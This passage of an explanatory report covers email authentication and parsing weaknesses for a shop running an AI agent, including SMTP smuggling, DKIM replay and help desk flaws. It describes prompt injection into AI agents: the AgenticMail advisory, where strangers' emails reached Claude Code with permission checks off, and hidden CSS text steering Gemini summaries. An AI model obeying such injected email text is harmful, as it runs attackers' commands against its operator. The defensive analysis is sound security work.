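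GMX fixed its servers in under two weeks, and Microsoft fixed its own by mid-October 2023. Cisco regarded the behaviour as a feature and refused to change the default, so SEC Consult advised customers to change the setting themselves. Postfix's *SMTP Smuggling* traces the cause to Sendmail, which began accepting bare line feeds decades earlier and which other servers copied. Postfix's maintainers complained that they hadn't received critical details before publication. Their first workaround stopped only the published form of the attack, as Venema, Postfix's author, warned at the time. A longer-term fix for all forms was still in testing.

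Not every product followed, and in 2024 researchers told Dark Reading that email gateways were still vulnerable in their default configuration (*20 Million Trusted Domains Vulnerable to Email Hosting Exploits*). Wang, Wang and colleagues have since built an online service that lets administrators test their own servers (*Email Spoofing with SMTP Smuggling*, 2025). The shop should run such a test, because a DMARC pass doesn't show whether its server has the fault.

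### DKIM replay

A DKIM signature doesn't depend on who delivers a message or who receives it. Anyone who has a signed email can therefore resend it to other people, and the signature will stay valid. This is called a DKIM replay attack, and the DKIM standard mentions the risk.

Chen and colleagues showed that attackers could also change what the recipient saw. DKIM requires a signature on the From field but only recommends signing others, such as Subject. American Airlines signed no header field except From, so an attacker could replace the subject of one of its genuine emails. Some domains also used an optional setting that limits the signature to the first part of the body. An attacker could then add text at the end and, if the Content-Type field was unsigned, make the email client show only the added text.

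Senders can prevent these changes by signing all the important fields and not using the length setting. They can also list a field one more time than it appears, which makes the signature fail if anyone adds another copy. Of the ten providers, only Yahoo did this in 2020. Mail.ru had switched it off because of compatibility problems but planned to bring it back.

These measures don't stop an attacker from resending an unchanged message. Under RFC 9989, any valid signature from an aligned domain still produces a pass, whoever the original recipient was. If the shop's manager once wrote "Approved, go ahead" to a supplier, the supplier could send that signed email to the agent.

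The shop could require both SPF and DKIM to align before it acts on such a message. A smuggled message normally has no valid signature from the impersonated domain, and a message replayed from an attacker's server doesn't pass SPF with an aligned envelope domain, so an attacker would have to combine the two techniques. But this rule would also reject a lot of forwarded mail, so it makes more sense for a few staff addresses than for customers.

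### The AgenticMail vulnerability

AgenticMail is software that gives AI agents email addresses. It can also connect a mailbox, called the "bridge inbox", to Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, which can run commands and edit files on its operator's computer. In June 2026, a security advisory disclosed that AgenticMail didn't check who had written to this mailbox.

Wiz's *GHSA-fq4x-789w-jg5h* describes a vulnerability in AgenticMail. When any outside email reached the bridge inbox, AgenticMail resumed the operator's last Claude Code session with permission checks turned off. It put the sender's address, the subject and up to 600 characters of the message into the prompt unchanged, so a stranger's text reached an agent that could run commands, change files, fetch web pages and act under the operator's login. The server that relayed mail to AgenticMail had to supply a secret, but that secret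 identified only the relay, not the sender.

Another handler in the same project, which received the operator's emailed answers to the agent's questions, did check the sender. AgenticMail accepted an answer only if the From address matched the operator's configured address, and it refused every answer if no address was configured. A comment in the code explained that incoming mail was untrusted. The Telegram handler also checked messages against the operator's chat identifier. The developers had recognised the problem for answers to questions but not for the more powerful function in the same project.

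The advisory describes a related flaw in how AgenticMail approved outgoing mail. It could hold an email until the operator replied with an approval, but it matched replies only by their In-Reply-To field and didn't check who sent them.

An attack on the bridge inbox could succeed only if the operator had a saved session less than 24 hours old, the installation routed outside mail to the bridge inbox, and the model followed the attacker's instructions. The check was missing regardless of these conditions, but the result was unpredictable because the model might not follow the instructions. The advisory's evidence is an analysis of the code, with instructions for a harmless test on one's own installation.

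Because of these conditions, the advisory gives a severity range from about 7.0 to about 9.0 out of 10. NVD's *CVE-2026-57495 Detail*, the entry in the US government's vulnerability database, lists GitHub's score of 8.2, or "high". GitLab's *GHSA-fq4x-789w-jg5h* (2026) gives a score of 5.9, or "medium", using an older version of the scoring system. Both scores count only damage to data integrity, not loss of confidentiality, although the advisory says that an attacker could steal files. An operator whose system meets all the conditions would do better to plan for the top of the range.

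Four AgenticMail packages needed updates. The fixed versions are 0.2.39 of `@agenticmail/claudecode`, 0.1.33 of `@agenticmail/codex`, 0.9.43 of `@agenticmail/core` and 0.5.71 of `@agenticmail/openclaw`.

### Is it enough to compare From addresses?

The advisory recommends that AgenticMail run its existing sender check before it resumes a session, mark the email's text as untrusted in the prompt, and keep permission checks on unless the mail comes from the operator. The sender check compares the From address with the operator's address. On its own, this would stop strangers who don't know the operator's address, but anyone who knows it can type it into the From field. Email addresses are rarely secret, and a developer's address often appears in public code.

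The comparison is much stronger if a mail server has already verified the domain with DMARC. An operator shouldn't assume this, because the domain may have no DMARC record, its policy may be "none", or the receiving server may deliver failed messages anyway. A program therefore needs a "pass" from a server inside its trust boundary, and must treat "none" and error results as failures. It should then compare the complete address, since a pass for a large public mail provider covers millions of customers. It must also refuse messages with several From fields or several From addresses, so that the address it compares is the one the server checked.

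Even when the sender address is verified, the operator depends on the mail provider to keep customers from using each other's addresses, and on nobody having stolen the account. That may be acceptable for a request to summarise a document, but it is weak protection for a session that can run any command.

### Ways to authorise commands by email

Suppose the shop's agent prepares refunds, but the manager has to approve any above €200. The manager would like to do this by email.

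The simplest method is a sender allowlist, which here holds only manager@shop.example. If the shop also requires a DMARC pass and compares the full address, the list keeps out ordinary forgeries. It doesn't stop someone who has broken into the manager's mailbox, and it doesn't prevent replay. The shop would accept an old "Approved" for a new refund unless it required each approval to name its refund and accepted each approval only once.

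A secret reply address protects against replay. For each refund, the shop sends the manager a request with a Reply-To address containing a long random string, which works only once, for that refund, and expires after perhaps an hour. The string can leak if the manager forwards the request or copies in a colleague, so the shop should still check the sender. The agent shouldn't have access to the string, because a hostile email might cause the model to reveal it. The shop also shouldn't treat every reply as approval, since an automatic out-of-office message would go to the same address.

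AgenticMail's approval function used its notification email's identifier in a similar way. Such an identifier is hard to keep private because other recipients of a reply can read it in the header.

The manager could also sign each approval with a personal key, using a standard such as S/MIME. This ties the message to the key's holder instead of to a whole domain, so a stolen mailbox password is no longer enough to forge an approval. Herr and Levine explain that S/MIME was considered for DMARC but was a poor fit, partly because distributing keys across the internet is difficult. That objection hardly applies to the shop, which has only one manager's key to store, though it would apply if the shop asked its customers to sign their mail. The signed text still has to name the refund and the amount, because a signed approval can be replayed like any other. These details should be in the body,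 since an ordinary S/MIME signature doesn't cover the Subject field.

Confirmation through another channel gives the best protection for large payments. The email only tells the manager that a refund is waiting, and the manager logs in to the shop's system to approve it. A forged, replayed or smuggled email can then do no more than draw the manager's attention. The approval page should take the amount and the recipient from the shop's records, not from the agent's summary, which a hostile message may have influenced. The login also has to be independent of the mailbox, because if the manager can reset the password by email alone, a thief who controls the mailbox can approve the refund.

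## Why do two programs read the same message differently?

The mail server, the filters, a clerk's mail client and the shop's agent may each parse the refund request. They usually read a well-formed message the same way. But each program repairs a malformed message in its own way, so two of them can extract different content from the same bytes, which is called parser disagreement.

Differences in how programs read a message become a security problem when one program checks the message and another uses it. A virus filter can't scan an attachment it fails to find, but the email client may still offer that attachment for download. The attack on iCloud with two From fields worked the same way.

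### Why programs repair malformed mail

If a program refused every message that breaks the standards, it would lose genuine mail. *A Modular and Adaptive System for Business Email Compromise Detection* (2023) describes a fraud filter whose developers saw almost every kind of malformed header and HTML in real traffic. The filter tries to treat such messages as the recipient's mail client would, but clients differ, so it can only imitate the ones its developers know about.

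The change log of MIME-tools, a Perl library for parsing email, shows how these repairs build up. According to Skoll (2025), who maintains the library, it began accepting encoded text in 2000 where the standards forbid it, because some mail programs put it there. In 2004 it started correcting "7-bit" to "7bit" and added a workaround for PDF files that Outlook had encoded incorrectly. Each change helped the library read real mail but also created a new way for it to differ from a stricter program.

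### Common causes

A MIME part should have one Content-Type field. Suppose a sender includes two, the first specifying plain text and the second multipart. A program that uses the first field treats the whole body as text, while one that uses the second splits it into parts and may find an attachment.

Boundaries cause similar trouble. The boundary string may be missing or empty, or the field may give two different ones. The program then has to guess where each part begins or treat the body as a single block.

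Base64 text can contain characters outside the 64 that the encoding uses. The MIME standard tells programs to ignore them, but some don't. The receipt in the refund request begins with `JVBERi0xLjcK`, which encodes nine bytes. If the sender adds an asterisk after the fourth character, a program that ignores it still gets all nine bytes, but one that stops there gets only `%PD` and may not recognise the file as a PDF.

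Senders can also write parameters such as file names in several ways. An extension to MIME allows a long name to be split into numbered pieces, or encoded if it contains accented letters. For example, these two lines together give the name receipt.pdf:

```
filename*0="receipt";
filename*1=".pdf"
```

When an attachment's name is split into pieces, a filter that blocks certain file types by name has to join the pieces first. In an informal note, Stein (2024) found that Apple's iOS Mail joined them correctly and wondered whether mail scanners did. A sender can also give one name in the ordinary form and a different one in the extended form. Since 2010, MIME-tools has used only the extended form when both are present, but an older program that doesn't support that form will use the ordinary one.

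Finally, programs differ in how they treat an email attached to another email. They might scan the inner message fully, scan only its text, or treat it as an opaque file. IRONSCALES's *The Attachment Inside the Attachment* describes a phishing email from April 2026 that hid its content in an attached email. IRONSCALES warns that many email gateways don't fully inspect such attachments. The company sells email security, so it may be overstating how many, but the case still shows that attackers use the method.

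### Four open-source programs compared

Andarzian and colleagues searched for differences in how programs read email using differential fuzzing, which automatically generates large numbers of unusual inputs, gives each one to several programs and compares the results. They tested the mail server Postfix, the spam filter SpamAssassin, the virus filter ClamAV and the mail client Evolution. They used Evolution's output as the reference and counted only differences from it.

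The researchers used two fuzzers. AFL++ changes existing messages and keeps the versions that make the programs run new code. It found 448 messages that at least one of the other programs read differently from Evolution. T-Reqs builds messages from a description of the MIME format. It produced many thousands of differences, which they reduced to 349 by removing messages that triggered the same code.

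These totals count test messages, and many of the differences had the same cause. Postfix doesn't decode base64, for instance, so any base64 content could produce a difference. The researchers examined messages by hand and identified 15 causes. They may have missed some, because they inspected only about half of the messages in the largest groups.

Four of the causes show how the programs' repairs differ:

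| Fault in the message | SpamAssassin | ClamAV | Evolution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two Content-Type fields | Uses the second | Uses the second | Uses the first |
| Two Content-Transfer-Encoding fields | Uses the second | Tries base64 anyway | Uses the first |
| Extra colon after the name Content-Transfer-Encoding | Ignores the field | Tries base64 anyway | Accepts the field |
| Extra colon before the boundary string | Divides the message into parts | Divides the message into parts | Does not divide it |

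The researchers tested which differences an attacker could exploit by connecting the programs into a working mail system and adding a second client, Thunderbird. They sent emails containing harmless test strings that SpamAssassin and ClamAV are designed to detect. Three of the 15 causes got the string past SpamAssassin. Duplicate Content-Type and Content-Transfer-Encoding fields worked with both clients, but the extra colon in the encoding field worked only with Evolution.

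In the attack with two Content-Type fields, the test string was in the preamble, the space before the first boundary. SpamAssassin divided the message into parts and missed the string. The clients treated the message as plain text and displayed everything, including the preamble.

None of the tests got anything past ClamAV. It tries base64 regardless of what the header says, which helped in at least one case. However, the researchers couldn't test three of the causes on ClamAV because its test string stops working if it's changed or if other data comes before it.

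Most of the parsing differences were therefore harmless in this system. The researchers suggest that the filters may also look at the message before parsing it, or that another component may change it slightly on the way. They tested only one combination of server and filters, and no commercial products. Evolution and Thunderbird also parsed several of the malformed messages differently, so two employees with different mail clients could see different text.

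AFL++ also found many memory corruption bugs in Postfix, ClamAV and Evolution. These bugs make a program read or write the wrong part of its memory, which can crash it and sometimes lets an attacker run code. The researchers were still analysing the bugs and gave no count. All three projects were already in OSS-Fuzz, Google's service for fuzzing open-source software, which had apparently missed the bugs. The researchers suspect the projects had given OSS-Fuzz poor test setups. A mail parser has to process a stranger's bytes before any content check can run, so a parser bug can be exploitable even if every later check works.

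### Commercial mail services and fixes

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Inbox Invasion*, looked for ways to get attachments past malware detectors. They used their tool, MIMEminer, to test 16 detectors, including those of Gmail and iCloud, and seven clients, including Outlook and Thunderbird. According to the summary of a later conference talk, Black Hat Asia's *Inbox Invasion* (2025), they found 19 new evasion methods, and every service and client they tested was affected.

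This result is much worse than the one for SpamAssassin and ClamAV. The number of combinations may partly explain the difference, since 16 detectors and seven clients make 112 possible pairs. An attacker needs only one method that works against the recipient's pair, and a provider usually can't control which client a customer uses.

Google, Apple, Coremail, Tencent and the developers of Amavis and MIME-tools acknowledged the reports. The two open-source projects, Amavis and MIME-tools, have also published their changes. In January 2024, MIME-tools gained a function that lets the calling program check whether a message is ambiguous, for example because a parameter appears twice. The next version, in February, extended the check to every part of a message. Skoll added a check for empty boundaries a year later, after a user pointed out that the function missed them.

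Amavis, which passes mail to virus and spam scanners, uses MIME-tools. Debian's *CVE-2024-28054* explains that when a message had several boundary parameters, Amavis could read it differently from some mail clients and fail to detect malware or a banned file type. NVD's *CVE-2024-28054* (2024) classifies the flaw as an "interpretation conflict". The corrected versions, 2.12.3 and 2.13.1, use the new MIME-tools function or, if the installed library is too old, their own check.

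Both projects chose to flag ambiguous messages instead of trying to pick the correct reading. This makes sense because a filter can't determine how the recipient's client will interpret a message. An administrator still has to install the update and decide what happens to flagged mail. In May 2025, Ubuntu's *CVE-2024-28054* (2024) listed fixes for releases from 20.04 onwards, while 18.04 and 16.04 still awaited evaluation.

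Programs that extract the same attachment may still interpret its contents differently. *My ZIP isn't your ZIP* (2025) examined differences between programs that open ZIP archives. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) examined Magika, a machine-learned classifier that Google uses to choose which malware detector inspects a file. Changing a handful of bytes was enough to make Magika send common file types, such as PDFs, to the wrong detector. Google's production classifier also misclassified the altered samples.

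### Disagreement over email addresses

The email address format is more complicated than most developers expect. An address can contain quoted text, comments in parentheses and encoded characters, and some mail servers still recognise routing notations from before the modern internet. Yet many websites use an address's domain to decide which organisation a user belongs to.

An attacker can exploit this by signing up with a specially constructed address. The website's check reads it as an address at company.example, but the software that sends the confirmation email decodes it differently and delivers the email to the attacker's domain. The attacker clicks the link, and the website records a verified address at company.example.

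*Splitting the email atom* (2024) describes several attacks of this kind by Gareth Heyes, a researcher at PortSwigger, which makes tools for testing web security. The websites he attacked most successfully used Ruby, and he traced the behaviour to Mail, a Ruby library with more than 508 million downloads. Mail decoded a notation meant for text such as names and subject lines, even when the notation appeared inside an address.

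Heyes was able to verify addresses at microsoft.com and mozilla.com on his GitHub test account. This could affect other companies, because Cloudflare's Zero Trust service can admit people to an internal network based on the domain of their GitHub email address. He also got around domain restrictions on Zendesk support centres and GitLab Enterprise servers. GitLab fixed the problem on 25 April 2024, and GitHub and Zendesk on 9 May, about three months after he reported it.

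The content management system Joomla had a flaw because it made an email address safe to display before decoding the domain. The PHP library that decoded the domain was faulty and could turn a specially constructed one into an HTML tag. Heyes used the tag to steal a security token from an administrator's page, and he could run code on the server with one click from the administrator. Joomla fixed the flaw in February 2024.

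Programs that read incoming mail can make similar mistakes with the From field. OSV's *CVE-2023-27043* (2023) reports that Python's email module, up to version 3.11.3, could take the wrong part of a header field as the address if the address contained a special character. A program that granted access by domain could then let in someone from outside the allowed domain.

A speaker at BSides Canberra (2025) described similar research on Jakarta Mail, a Java library. The speaker recalled Heyes's findings while studying the library for a client whose software depended on it. elttam's *Jakarta Mail primitives* examines how the library and a common Java address check handle unusual addresses. It focuses on applications that give extra privileges to a particular domain. An attacker may be able to verify an address at their own domain that still passes the application's test for the privileged one.

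PortSwigger advises developers to turn off decoding of encoded text in addresses, to validate addresses even when they come from a login provider such as GitHub, and never to authorise anyone by email domain alone. The shop could go further and send a clerk any message whose From address contains quotation marks, comments or encoded characters. Few customers have such addresses. The rule shouldn't apply to the display name, where encoding is normal for names with accents.

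### When a clerk and an agent see different messages

Two readers can also disagree about a message that follows every rule. A typical mail client shows either the plain text part or the HTML part, and the two need not match. HTML adds another difference, because its styling language, CSS, can hide text from a person while leaving it in the message. Here is a harmless example:

```
Content-Type: multipart/alternative; boundary="alt"

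--alt
Content-Type: text/plain; charset=utf-8

The kettle arrived broken. Please refund order 4417.
--alt
Content-Type: text/html; charset=utf-8

<p>The kettle arrived today. Thank you!</p>
<p style="display:none">The box was blue.</p>
--alt--
```

The setting `display:none` tells the client not to show the second paragraph. What each reader gets depends on how the shop has set up its software:

| Reader | Message |
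|---|---|
| Clerk, using a client that shows HTML | The kettle arrived today. Thank you! |
| Agent, given the plain text part | The kettle arrived broken. Please refund order 4417. |
| Agent, given the HTML part with the tags removed | The kettle arrived today. Thank you! The box was blue. |

If the agent reads the plain text and issues a refund, a clerk who reviews the ticket will find only a thank-you note and may conclude that the agent made a mistake. A sender who wanted to influence the agent could put text where only the agent would read it. To review the agent's decisions properly, the clerk needs to see the exact text the agent received.

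The shop could compare the two parts automatically, but a difference doesn't prove bad intent. The plain text version of a newsletter may contain little more than a link to a web page. Many marketing emails also include a preheader, a line that inboxes show as a preview beside the subject but that is hidden when the message is open.

Email clients also differ in what they hide. *Re: What's Up Johnny?* (2019) points out that no standard defines which HTML elements a client should support. Developers who want to extract only the visible text therefore have to choose which client to imitate, as developers of virus filters do.

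### Hidden text in real mail

Spammers were hiding text from people long before AI agents read email. *Exploring Content Concealment in Email* (Betts, Biddle and colleagues, 2024) studies how attackers use HTML and CSS to hide content and get past filters. One method is to add irrelevant text that the filter reads but the recipient doesn't see. Cisco Talos' *Too salty to handle* describes a phishing email that hid such text in its preheader by making it fully transparent, and used several other settings to keep it hidden in different email clients.

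Hidden characters can also break up a word. In a phishing email that imitated the security company Norton LifeLock, the sender put characters with no width between the letters of the name. Cisco Talos' *Seasoning email threats with hidden text salting* explains that people can't see these characters but most email parsers still count them. The recipient reads "Norton LifeLock", while a filter that searches for the name doesn't find it.

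In *Email Cloaking*, Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested this by adding 16 CSS settings that make text invisible, one at a time, to known spam. They sent 2,240 test messages to their own accounts at 14 email providers and report that some reached the inbox at 12 of them, including Gmail and iCloud.

An email can contain a paragraph that stays hidden until the recipient forwards the message. *Kobold letters*, published in 2024, shows how to do this with CSS. In Gmail, an attacker only had to hide the paragraph, because Gmail removed the styling when it forwarded a message. Google confirmed in April 2024 that it was working on a fix. At the shop, an employee might read a supplier's email, find nothing wrong and forward it to the agent with a paragraph the employee never saw.

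The same gap affects language models. In July 2025, TechSpot's *Google Gemini vulnerable to a stupidly easy prompt injection attack* reported that Gmail's AI summaries could follow instructions in white text with a font size of zero. Webmail services try to remove dangerous code from HTML before they display it. *CSS:the bomb inside your inbox* (Heyes, August 2026) demonstrated ways around this protection using only CSS. *Webmail CSS Attacks Expose a New Risk for AI-Powered Email Tools* (Paganini, 2026) reported that the attacks covered six services, including Outlook and Gmail, and that some of the attacks manipulated AI tools connected to the inbox.

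### Scanning every plausible reading

In March 2026, Jianjun Chen proposed a defence against disagreements over MIME. Chen (2026), in *Defensive Handling of MIME Parsing Ambiguities in Email Delivery*, starts from the principle that a filter should scan at least everything that a recipient's client might extract. The receiving system follows these steps:

1. Look for faults that often cause disagreement, and class each one as fatal or ambiguous. By default, empty boundaries, null characters in MIME headers and directly conflicting structural fields are fatal.
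2. Reject or quarantine any message with a fatal fault.
3. Parse the remaining messages strictly, as the standards require.
4. Parse them again in a "compatible" way that imitates the repairs common clients are known to make.
5. Combine everything that either parse extracted, and scan all of it. One malicious file normally condemns the whole message.
6. If the compatible parse extracted anything that the strict one didn't, treat the message as ambiguous. The default is to quarantine it, although an administrator can allow delivery after a clean scan.

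The strict parse must extract everything the standards require. For the receipt, it has to ignore the stray asterisk and produce the complete PDF, even if the filter's usual decoder would stop early. The compatible parse should imitate only what real clients do, because inventing new repairs would create more differences in how programs read a message.

All this takes more computing time, and an attacker could send messages designed to use as much of it as possible. Chen therefore requires limits on size, nesting and processing time, and says a system must hold back messages that exceed them. The scanner may also intrude on privacy by processing content that no recipient would have seen.

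Some genuine mail will end up in quarantine because much of it is malformed. The draft doesn't estimate how much, but it recommends introducing the checks gradually. An administrator would first only log the faults, then report them internally, then quarantine messages, and finally reject those with faults that rarely occur in genuine mail. The server can report its findings in a new header field, MIME-Ambiguity-Results. A sender can forge this field as easily as Authentication-Results, so programs must ignore copies from outside the trust boundary.

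The proposal is an individual Internet-Draft, a type of document that anyone can submit to the IETF, not a standard. Chen is its only author. The first version was dated 12 March 2026 and was due to expire on 13 September. It was still the current version in late August, so the draft has expired unless Chen has renewed it since.

Chen designed the method for malware scanners, which can examine several versions of an attachment and stop the message if any is dangerous. The shop's agent has to act on one version. If the strict and compatible parses disagree, the shop would do better to give the message to a clerk than to let the agent choose. But comparing the parses wouldn't catch the email about the kettle, because both would extract the same two parts.

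## What goes wrong when ordinary software trusts a field in a message?

If the shop used help desk software with no language model, nobody could talk it into issuing a refund, because it would follow fixed rules. But an email could still let a stranger run commands on the software's server. Attackers have taken over mail systems through the Cc field and the names of files inside an attachment.

Security engineers look for such flaws by tracing data from a source to a sink. A source is a point where untrusted data enters a program, such as the Subject field. A sink is an operation that can do harm if it receives the wrong data, such as running a command. A display name does nothing while it sits in the mailbox, but if a program copies it into a web page without escaping its special characters, the browser may treat part of it as code.

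Web pages, database queries and file paths give special meaning to different characters, so a single filter applied when the email arrives can't make a value safe everywhere. The apostrophe in O'Brien has no special meaning in the text of a web page, but in a database query it can mark the end of a piece of text. A program that deleted all apostrophes would misspell the customer's name and still let through slashes, which separate folders in a file path.

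| Value the sender chose | Sink | What can go wrong | Standard remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attachment name | Saving a file | The name points to another folder or has a special meaning to the server | Generate a new name |
| Display name or subject | Web page | The browser runs part of the value as a script | Encode the value when displaying it |
| Cc address, or a file name inside an archive | Shell command | The shell runs part of the value as a command | Start the program directly, without a shell |
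| Subject | Database query | The database treats part of the value as part of the query | Send the query and the value separately |
| Ticket number | Ticket lookup | The sender reaches somebody else's ticket | Use unguessable identifiers and check permissions |

An attacker can exploit the ticket lookup with an ordinary number such as 4417, without any special characters, if the program lets anyone who knows a ticket's number see the ticket.

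### An attachment name in FreeScout

FreeScout is an open-source help desk that turns incoming email into support tickets. In March 2026, OX Security's *Mail2Shell* described a flaw, CVE-2026-28289, that let a stranger run code on a FreeScout server by emailing any mailbox connected to it. Nobody at the receiving organisation had to open the message or click anything.

The attack depended on a file called `.htaccess`. Apache, a widely used web server, can read a folder's settings from a file with that name in the folder. Someone who can save their own `.htaccess` file there may be able to make Apache run other files as programs.

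FreeScout's developers had just tried to prevent this. OSV's *CVE-2026-27636* explains that their list of restricted file types had omitted `.htaccess` files, so a logged-in user could upload one. In version 1.8.206, they began altering any file name that started with a period. OX Security's *FreeScout RCE Enables Full System Takeover* points out that this rule covers configuration files that a list might miss.

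But FreeScout applied the rule too early. It processed names in this order:

1. If the name begins with a period, alter it.
2. Remove invisible characters.
3. Save the file under the resulting name.

An attacker could put a zero-width space, which is invisible, before the period at the start of a filename. The name passed FreeScout's check because it no longer began with a period. FreeScout then removed the space and saved the file as `.htaccess`. NVD's *CVE-2026-28289 Detail* (2026) classes this as a time-of-check to time-of-use flaw, in which a value changes after the program has checked it. This resembles parser disagreement, except that one program produced both versions of the name.

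NVD describes an attack by a logged-in user with permission to upload files. OX Security found that an attacker without an account could email a file instead, because FreeScout also saved attachments from strangers. The attacker could predict where FreeScout would put the file and reach it through the website.

The server also had to run Apache with the AllowOverride All setting, which FreeScout's maintainers describe as common. SecurityWeek's *Critical FreeScout Vulnerability Leads to Full Server Compromise* gives the vulnerability a severity score of 10 out of 10. OX Security counted about 1,100 FreeScout servers on the public internet but did not count how many had this setting. An assessment added to MITRE's *CVE-2026-28289* on 4 March recorded no exploitation as of that date.

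Version 1.8.207 fixed the flaw. OX Security recommends turning off AllowOverride All even on an updated server, so that uploaded files can't change Apache's settings.

The general remedy for this error is to normalise the field before checking it. The program decodes the field fully and removes unwanted characters, checks the result, and then uses exactly the value it checked.

Not using the file name the sender chose is safer still. The shop could save Dana's receipt under a random name such as `7f3a91c2`, in a folder that the web server doesn't publish, and keep "receipt.pdf" in the database as a label. The developers then wouldn't need to know every dangerous file name. FreeScout's list of forbidden endings has failed more than once. According to OSV's *CVE-2026-53593*, an earlier fix had added `.phtml` and `.phar` to the list but missed `.pht`, which an attacker could use to upload a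 script and run commands. Version 1.8.224 fixed this.

### A display name in osTicket

osTicket is another open-source help desk. NVD's *CVE-2026-38444 Detail* describes how version 1.18.3 took the display name from the From field of an emailed reply and stored it unchanged. If the name contained a script, the script could run in the browser of a person who later viewed the ticket. This is called stored cross-site scripting. The browser treats the script as part of the help desk's own website, so the script can generally read what that person can read there and act in their name.

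The standard remedy is output encoding, which replaces characters that have a special meaning in HTML with codes that only display them. The display name in this example contains a harmless tag for bold text:

| Treatment | Text in the page's code | What the reader sees |
|---|---|---|
| Inserted unchanged | `Dana <b>Reyes</b>` | Dana **Reyes** |
| Encoded | `Dana &lt;b&gt;Reyes&lt;/b&gt;` | Dana \<b\>Reyes\</b\> |

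The patch quoted in SentinelOne's *CVE-2026-38444* cleans the name before storing it and encodes it for display. The encoding matters more because it also neutralises malicious names that osTicket stored before the update.

The same version had a similar flaw in how it handled subject lines. OSV's *CVE-2026-38446* reports that osTicket inserted them into several staff pages without proper encoding. A developer who encodes values by hand has to remember to do so on each page. Many web frameworks now encode every value by default, so a developer would have to deliberately turn encoding off for a value to create this flaw.

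Encoding the HTML part of an email would make the clerk see tags rather than a formatted message, so a help desk can instead remove all markup except a short list of harmless tags. The CSS attacks on webmail show that this is hard to get right. Displaying the message in an isolated frame that can't run scripts adds protection if any harmful markup gets through.

Attachments can cause the same problem. OSV's *CVE-2026-73531* (2026) describes a flaw in django-helpdesk versions before 2.3.3 that let HTML attachments open as pages on the help desk's own site. A script in the file could then run with the access of the staff member who opened it. The server should have told the browser to download such files. Many services also keep attachments on a separate domain, so that a script in an attachment can't reach the help desk's pages.

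### Shell commands in Barracuda and Zimbra

Mail gateways inspect messages before they reach anyone's mailbox, so attackers may be able to exploit a flaw in a gateway even if every employee ignores the email. Barracuda's Email Security Gateway had such a flaw, CVE-2023-2868, in the way it scanned TAR archives, which bundle several files into one.

The gateway ran an external program to unpack each archive, and it put the names of the files inside the archive into a shell command. A shell, which is a program that interprets typed commands, gives special meaning to characters such as quotation marks and semicolons. Barracuda's developers had put quotation marks around the file name, but an attacker could include quotation marks in the name and add their own commands.

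Larsen, Palmisano and colleagues (2023) examined the attacks for Mandiant, Google's security company, in *Barracuda ESG Zero-Day Vulnerability*. Each malicious archive they recovered held five files. The attack was in the first file's name, and all five files contained only random text. The attackers sometimes gave the archive a file extension such as `.jpg`, and the gateway still unpacked it.

The emails looked like badly written spam. Larsen and colleagues think the attackers did this on purpose, so that filters would flag the messages or analysts wouldn't bother to investigate them. The FBI's *Suspected PRC Cyber Actors Continue to Globally Exploit Barracuda ESG Zero-Day Vulnerability* (2023) explains that the gateway only had to receive the email for the attack to work, so either outcome suited the attackers.

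Mandiant attributed the campaign to a group that spies for China. The campaign began by 10 October 2022, but Barracuda didn't discover it until 19 May 2023. Almost a third of the affected organisations were government agencies. When Barracuda began releasing patches on 21 May, the attackers altered their malware to keep their access, then increased their activity against victims in at least 16 countries. Some of the malware received commands through later emails. One program decrypted the Content-ID field of incoming messages and ran the result as a command.

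In August 2023 the FBI called the patches ineffective and told customers to remove all the appliances immediately. It also advised them to replace the passwords and certificates stored on the devices. According to *CVE-2023-7102*, a post by scaveza on the security company Tenable's forum, the same group exploited another flaw in the product that December.

Zimbra, an email server used by many organisations, had a comparable flaw in an optional service called postjournal. ThreatDown's *Zimbra SMTP vulnerability is being exploited in numbers* reports that an attacker could exploit the flaw, CVE-2024-45519, with a specially written Cc field. CSA Singapore's *Critical Vulnerability in Zimbra Collaboration Suite (ZCS)* (2024) rates the flaw's severity at 9.8 out of 10.

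Zimbra released patches on 4 September 2024. Help Net Security's *Critical Zimbra RCE vulnerability under mass exploitation (CVE-2024-45519)* reports that researchers published a technical analysis with a demonstration on 27 September, and that attacks began the next day. The US cybersecurity agency CISA added the flaw to its list of exploited vulnerabilities on 3 October, according to GCVE, a public vulnerability database. The security company Cyble found more than 90,000 Zimbra servers on the internet with older flaws still unpatched. That figure shows how slowly administrators update Zimbra, but it doesn't measure exposure to this flaw, because postjournal is off by default.

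Cyble explains that the patch added input checks and replaced a function called `popen` with one called `execvp`. The difference, in simplified form, is this:

```
popen("scan " + name)      a shell interprets the whole line
execvp("scan", [name])     the program receives the name as one argument
```

With `execvp`, no shell interprets the special characters. The program still has to handle the argument safely. For example, it might treat a name that begins with a hyphen as an option. Database libraries offer similar protection through parameterised queries, which send the value separately from the query text.

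Neither technique helps if the parser itself has a memory bug, so developers run each parser in a separate process with no network connection, no passwords and access to only the file it is reading. An attacker who takes over such a process still has to break out of it. The commands injected into the Barracuda gateway ran with administrator privileges, on a machine that could connect to the attackers' servers and sometimes held passwords for the customer's wider network.

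### Replies attached to the wrong ticket

In ticket threading, a help desk decides whether each incoming email opens a new ticket or belongs to an existing one. *Scary Tickets*, an account of research on the help desk service Zendesk, describes several signals that can link an email to a ticket, including reply header fields, a ticket number in the recipient address and a hidden reference in the body, all of which the sender controls.

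In 2024, a 15-year-old researcher who published as Daniel found that outsiders could use threading to read other people's Zendesk tickets. Zendesk gave each ticket a reply address with a sequential number in it, like support+4417@shop.example. It also let a customer add someone to a ticket by copying them on a reply. An attacker could send a reply that forged the customer's address in the From field and listed the attacker's own address in Cc. Zendesk then gave the attacker access to the full ticket history.

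NVD's *CVE-2024-49193 Detail* (2024) attributes the attack to predictable ticket addresses, weak detection of forged senders, and the use of the Cc field to grant access. Fixing any one of these would have made the attack much harder. The attacker couldn't have found the ticket if its address had included a long random string. Zendesk would have rejected the forged reply if it had checked senders reliably. The attacker wouldn't have seen the ticket's history if Cc had only sent a copy of the new message.

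HackerOne, which screened reports for Zendesk, initially rejected Daniel's report because the programme excluded email spoofing. Daniel then told individual companies, which paid more than $50,000 in rewards, and many of them turned off the copying feature. Zendesk confirmed a fix on 2 July 2024. It began using a second spam filter's score for emails it was about to add to existing tickets, and held back verification emails from Apple for review. A spam score can catch many forgeries, but it estimates how suspicious a message looks and doesn't establish who sent it.

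The shop should use a random identifier to find the ticket and then decide separately what the sender may do with it. A reply from an unknown address could appear as an unverified comment that only staff can see. Adding a person to the ticket or changing the delivery address should require a login. Like Zendesk, AgenticMail's approval function mistakenly treated a matching identifier as sufficient permission.

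### The Ticket Trick

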